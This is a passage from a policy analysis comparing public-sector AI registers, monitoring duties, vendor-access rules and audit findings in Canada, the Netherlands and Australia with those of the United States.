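Canada published its first federal AI register on 28 November 2025, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Each entry records the system's purpose and whether a vendor or the government built it (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

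The Secretariat compiled the register from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests. Departments then validated the data. This method can find systems that their owners would not have thought to report, but not those missing from earlier documents, such as a feature a vendor recently added.

The first version of Canada's AI register contains little about monitoring. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* calls for a second version by the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that a draft was on schedule. The new version would describe how developers trained each model and how the department checks quality, measures success and identifies bias. If departments fill in those fields with actual results, the register will be more informative than the American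 yes-or-no question.

Canada's federal auditors have tested at least one system themselves. In an October 2025 report on the tax agency's contact centres, the Auditor General said that auditors had asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions and that it answered two correctly. Six questions are far too few to measure accuracy (the true rate could be between about 10% and 70%), but they were enough to show that taxpayers were getting wrong answers.

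The federal directive doesn't bind the provinces. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026), published in May, examined how the province approves and monitors AI. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported that the audit found the province's AI strategy lacked several key components and that thousands of civil servants were using unsafe AI websites. The auditor also found inaccuracies in the notes that AI scribes write for some family doctors and other health workers.

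Civil servants can open these websites without buying anything, as with the free trials in American cities, so neither an access clause nor a register built from procurement records would cover them. The scribes went through a formal competition, and the auditor's report includes the criteria for judging the bidders, but doctors still received inaccurate notes.

### The Netherlands

Dutch interest in government algorithms grew after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring system. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, went further than most of its counterparts by assessing nine government algorithms individually. It applied a fixed set of requirements, including ones for the model, data, privacy and IT security. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

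Two of the agencies with weaker results, the immigration directorate of the justice ministry and the National Office for Identity Data, had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers who was responsible for what. The identity office used its algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not check the judgments itself. It could have done so with a held-out test set of photographs that included people with different skin tones.

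The Netherlands Court of Audit's next major report on the subject, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using or having used, of which 167 were experiments. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The Court concluded that the government does not know whether many of its systems work as intended.

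Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register, a public website that opened in December 2022. No law required organisations to register their systems when the Court made its count. It is reasonable to leave out experiments, but the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, gives the number of systems in use as 120. Even if all the registered systems were among those 120, at least four in five systems in use were missing from the register.

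The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to class their systems as low-risk, since the AI Act requires much more of high-risk ones. American agencies have the same incentive under M-25-21. The incentive may be weaker for Dutch organisations when they buy a system, because under the Act the vendor classifies the system first.

A member of the lower house asked the government about the missing risk assessments in October 2024, and the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2025) records the state secretary's answers from January. A Senate committee later asked about the report, and the government replied in May, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025). The government had aimed to have at least its high-risk systems in the register by the end of 2025. There seems to be no newer count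 comparable to the Court's, so it is hard to say how much the register's coverage has improved.

No general rule currently guarantees Dutch public bodies access to a vendor's system, but they can get it by contract, and some began doing so early. The EU's model clauses grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms.

### Australia

Australian agencies publish a statement about their AI as a whole instead of listing each use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* has required these statements since February 2025. An agency must explain why it uses AI, where AI may significantly affect the public without a human intermediary, and how it monitors the effectiveness of deployed systems. The policy does not cover the defence and intelligence agencies.

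A transparency statement can describe monitoring in general terms without naming any system or vendor. Researchers at the University of Sydney checked agencies' compliance and found that many had made their statements hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions. Agencies can also rewrite a statement without leaving the old one online, so a project at the Australian National University saves copies and compares the wording over time, as ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* explains.

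The second version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and phases in duties closer to the American ones. Agencies must name an accountable owner for each significant use, assess its impact and keep a register. The register is internal, so the public still sees only the statement. The Digital Transformation Agency also publishes optional model clauses for buying AI, but the policy doesn't guarantee a right to test a vendor's model.

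The best evidence on Australian monitoring comes from the tax office, and most of it concerns models the office built itself. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) judged the office's arrangements for governing AI partly effective. The tax office had 43 of its own models in production in May 2024. The audit found that by August 2024 the office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of its production models.

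The auditors also found that the office did not adequately monitor its 14 newest models, according to *ATO building AI models without specific governance policies*, a report on the news site InnovationAus. Some of these models automatically flag possible tax non-compliance for staff to review. If one became less accurate, taxpayers could face more unjustified reviews before anyone noticed.

The tax office's staff had the code, the data and the outcomes of past reviews for these models, with no vendor controlling access, yet they did too little monitoring. Poor access therefore can't be the only reason agencies fail to monitor purchased AI. An agency that gets better contract terms will also need someone with the time and the instructions to use them.

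The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven audit recommendations and, in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025), acknowledged the importance of strong oversight of its models. Other agencies may be no better prepared. *AI governance in government*, by the law firm Mallesons, cites audit office figures showing that, of 56 public bodies that used AI in 2023–24, 36 had a governance policy for it and only 15 had a policy on assurance, meaning checks that the AI works as it should. The audit office plans to start with audits of governance while it builds the skills for more technical ones.

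### How the four compare with the United States

| Country | What agencies must disclose | Monitoring after purchase | Access to the vendor's system | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A record for each tool with significant influence on public decisions or direct public contact | No general AI rule; yearly published indicators for most contracts over £5 million | Left to the contract | Few records until 2025; no systematic learning from pilots |
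| Canada | A scored assessment and information on effectiveness; a central register | Scheduled monitoring at all four risk levels | Required for proprietary software, for audits, investigations and similar purposes | Wrong answers from a federal tax chatbot; inaccurate AI medical notes in Ontario |
| Netherlands | A public register, with no legal duty to use it at the 2024 count | No general AI rule until the AI Act's duties apply | Left to the contract | Six of nine algorithms failed basic requirements in 2022; 5% of systems registered in 2024 |
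| Australia | One statement for each agency | A description of monitoring in the statement; newer duties for significant uses | Left to the contract, with optional model clauses | Inadequate monitoring of the tax office's 14 newest models |
| United States | An inventory entry for most uses, with questions on safeguards for deployed high-impact uses | Ongoing monitoring of high-impact uses | Regular testing on the agency's own data, where applicable | Missing authorizations, reviews and records |

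The biggest substantive difference is that Canada requires monitoring at every risk level. A Canadian department that lowers a tool's score avoids some reviews and approvals but must still monitor outcomes, whereas an American agency that removes the high-impact label no longer has to monitor the tool. Canada's requirement is less detailed, though. It calls for a process and a schedule, while M-25-21 also requires that monitoring be able to detect changes to the system and its setting.

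The two countries' access rules also differ in substance. OMB's purchasing rules provide for regular tests on data the vendor hasn't seen, so they are better for catching a decline early. Canada's rule covers every released version and allows outside auditors in, so it is better for investigating a decision after the fact. An agency could ask for both in one contract. An office would use the American rule several times a year, so it would soon learn if the vendor resisted. Departments that use an access right only in an emergency may not discover until then that it is unworkable.

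At least in law, Canada's duty to publish effectiveness and Britain's duty to publish supplier indicators also go further than the US inventory, in which agencies state only that they have a monitoring process. Either duty could let outsiders see results. A serious weakness of both is that departments decide whether the published figures measure accuracy.

The registers differ mostly in form. British records are more detailed than American entries and Canada's register is shorter, but all of them rely largely on officials to recognize AI and describe it accurately. The totals are a poor basis for ranking countries because the UK's 125 records cover only certain kinds of tool, the Dutch 433 include abandoned systems, and the American total includes hundreds of research uses. Australia's statements are less useful than the American inventory for tracing a particular system.

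Auditors in these countries generally look more at policies and records than at error rates. The Dutch assessment of nine algorithms is the clearest exception, and American auditors could copy its method with GAO's existing framework.
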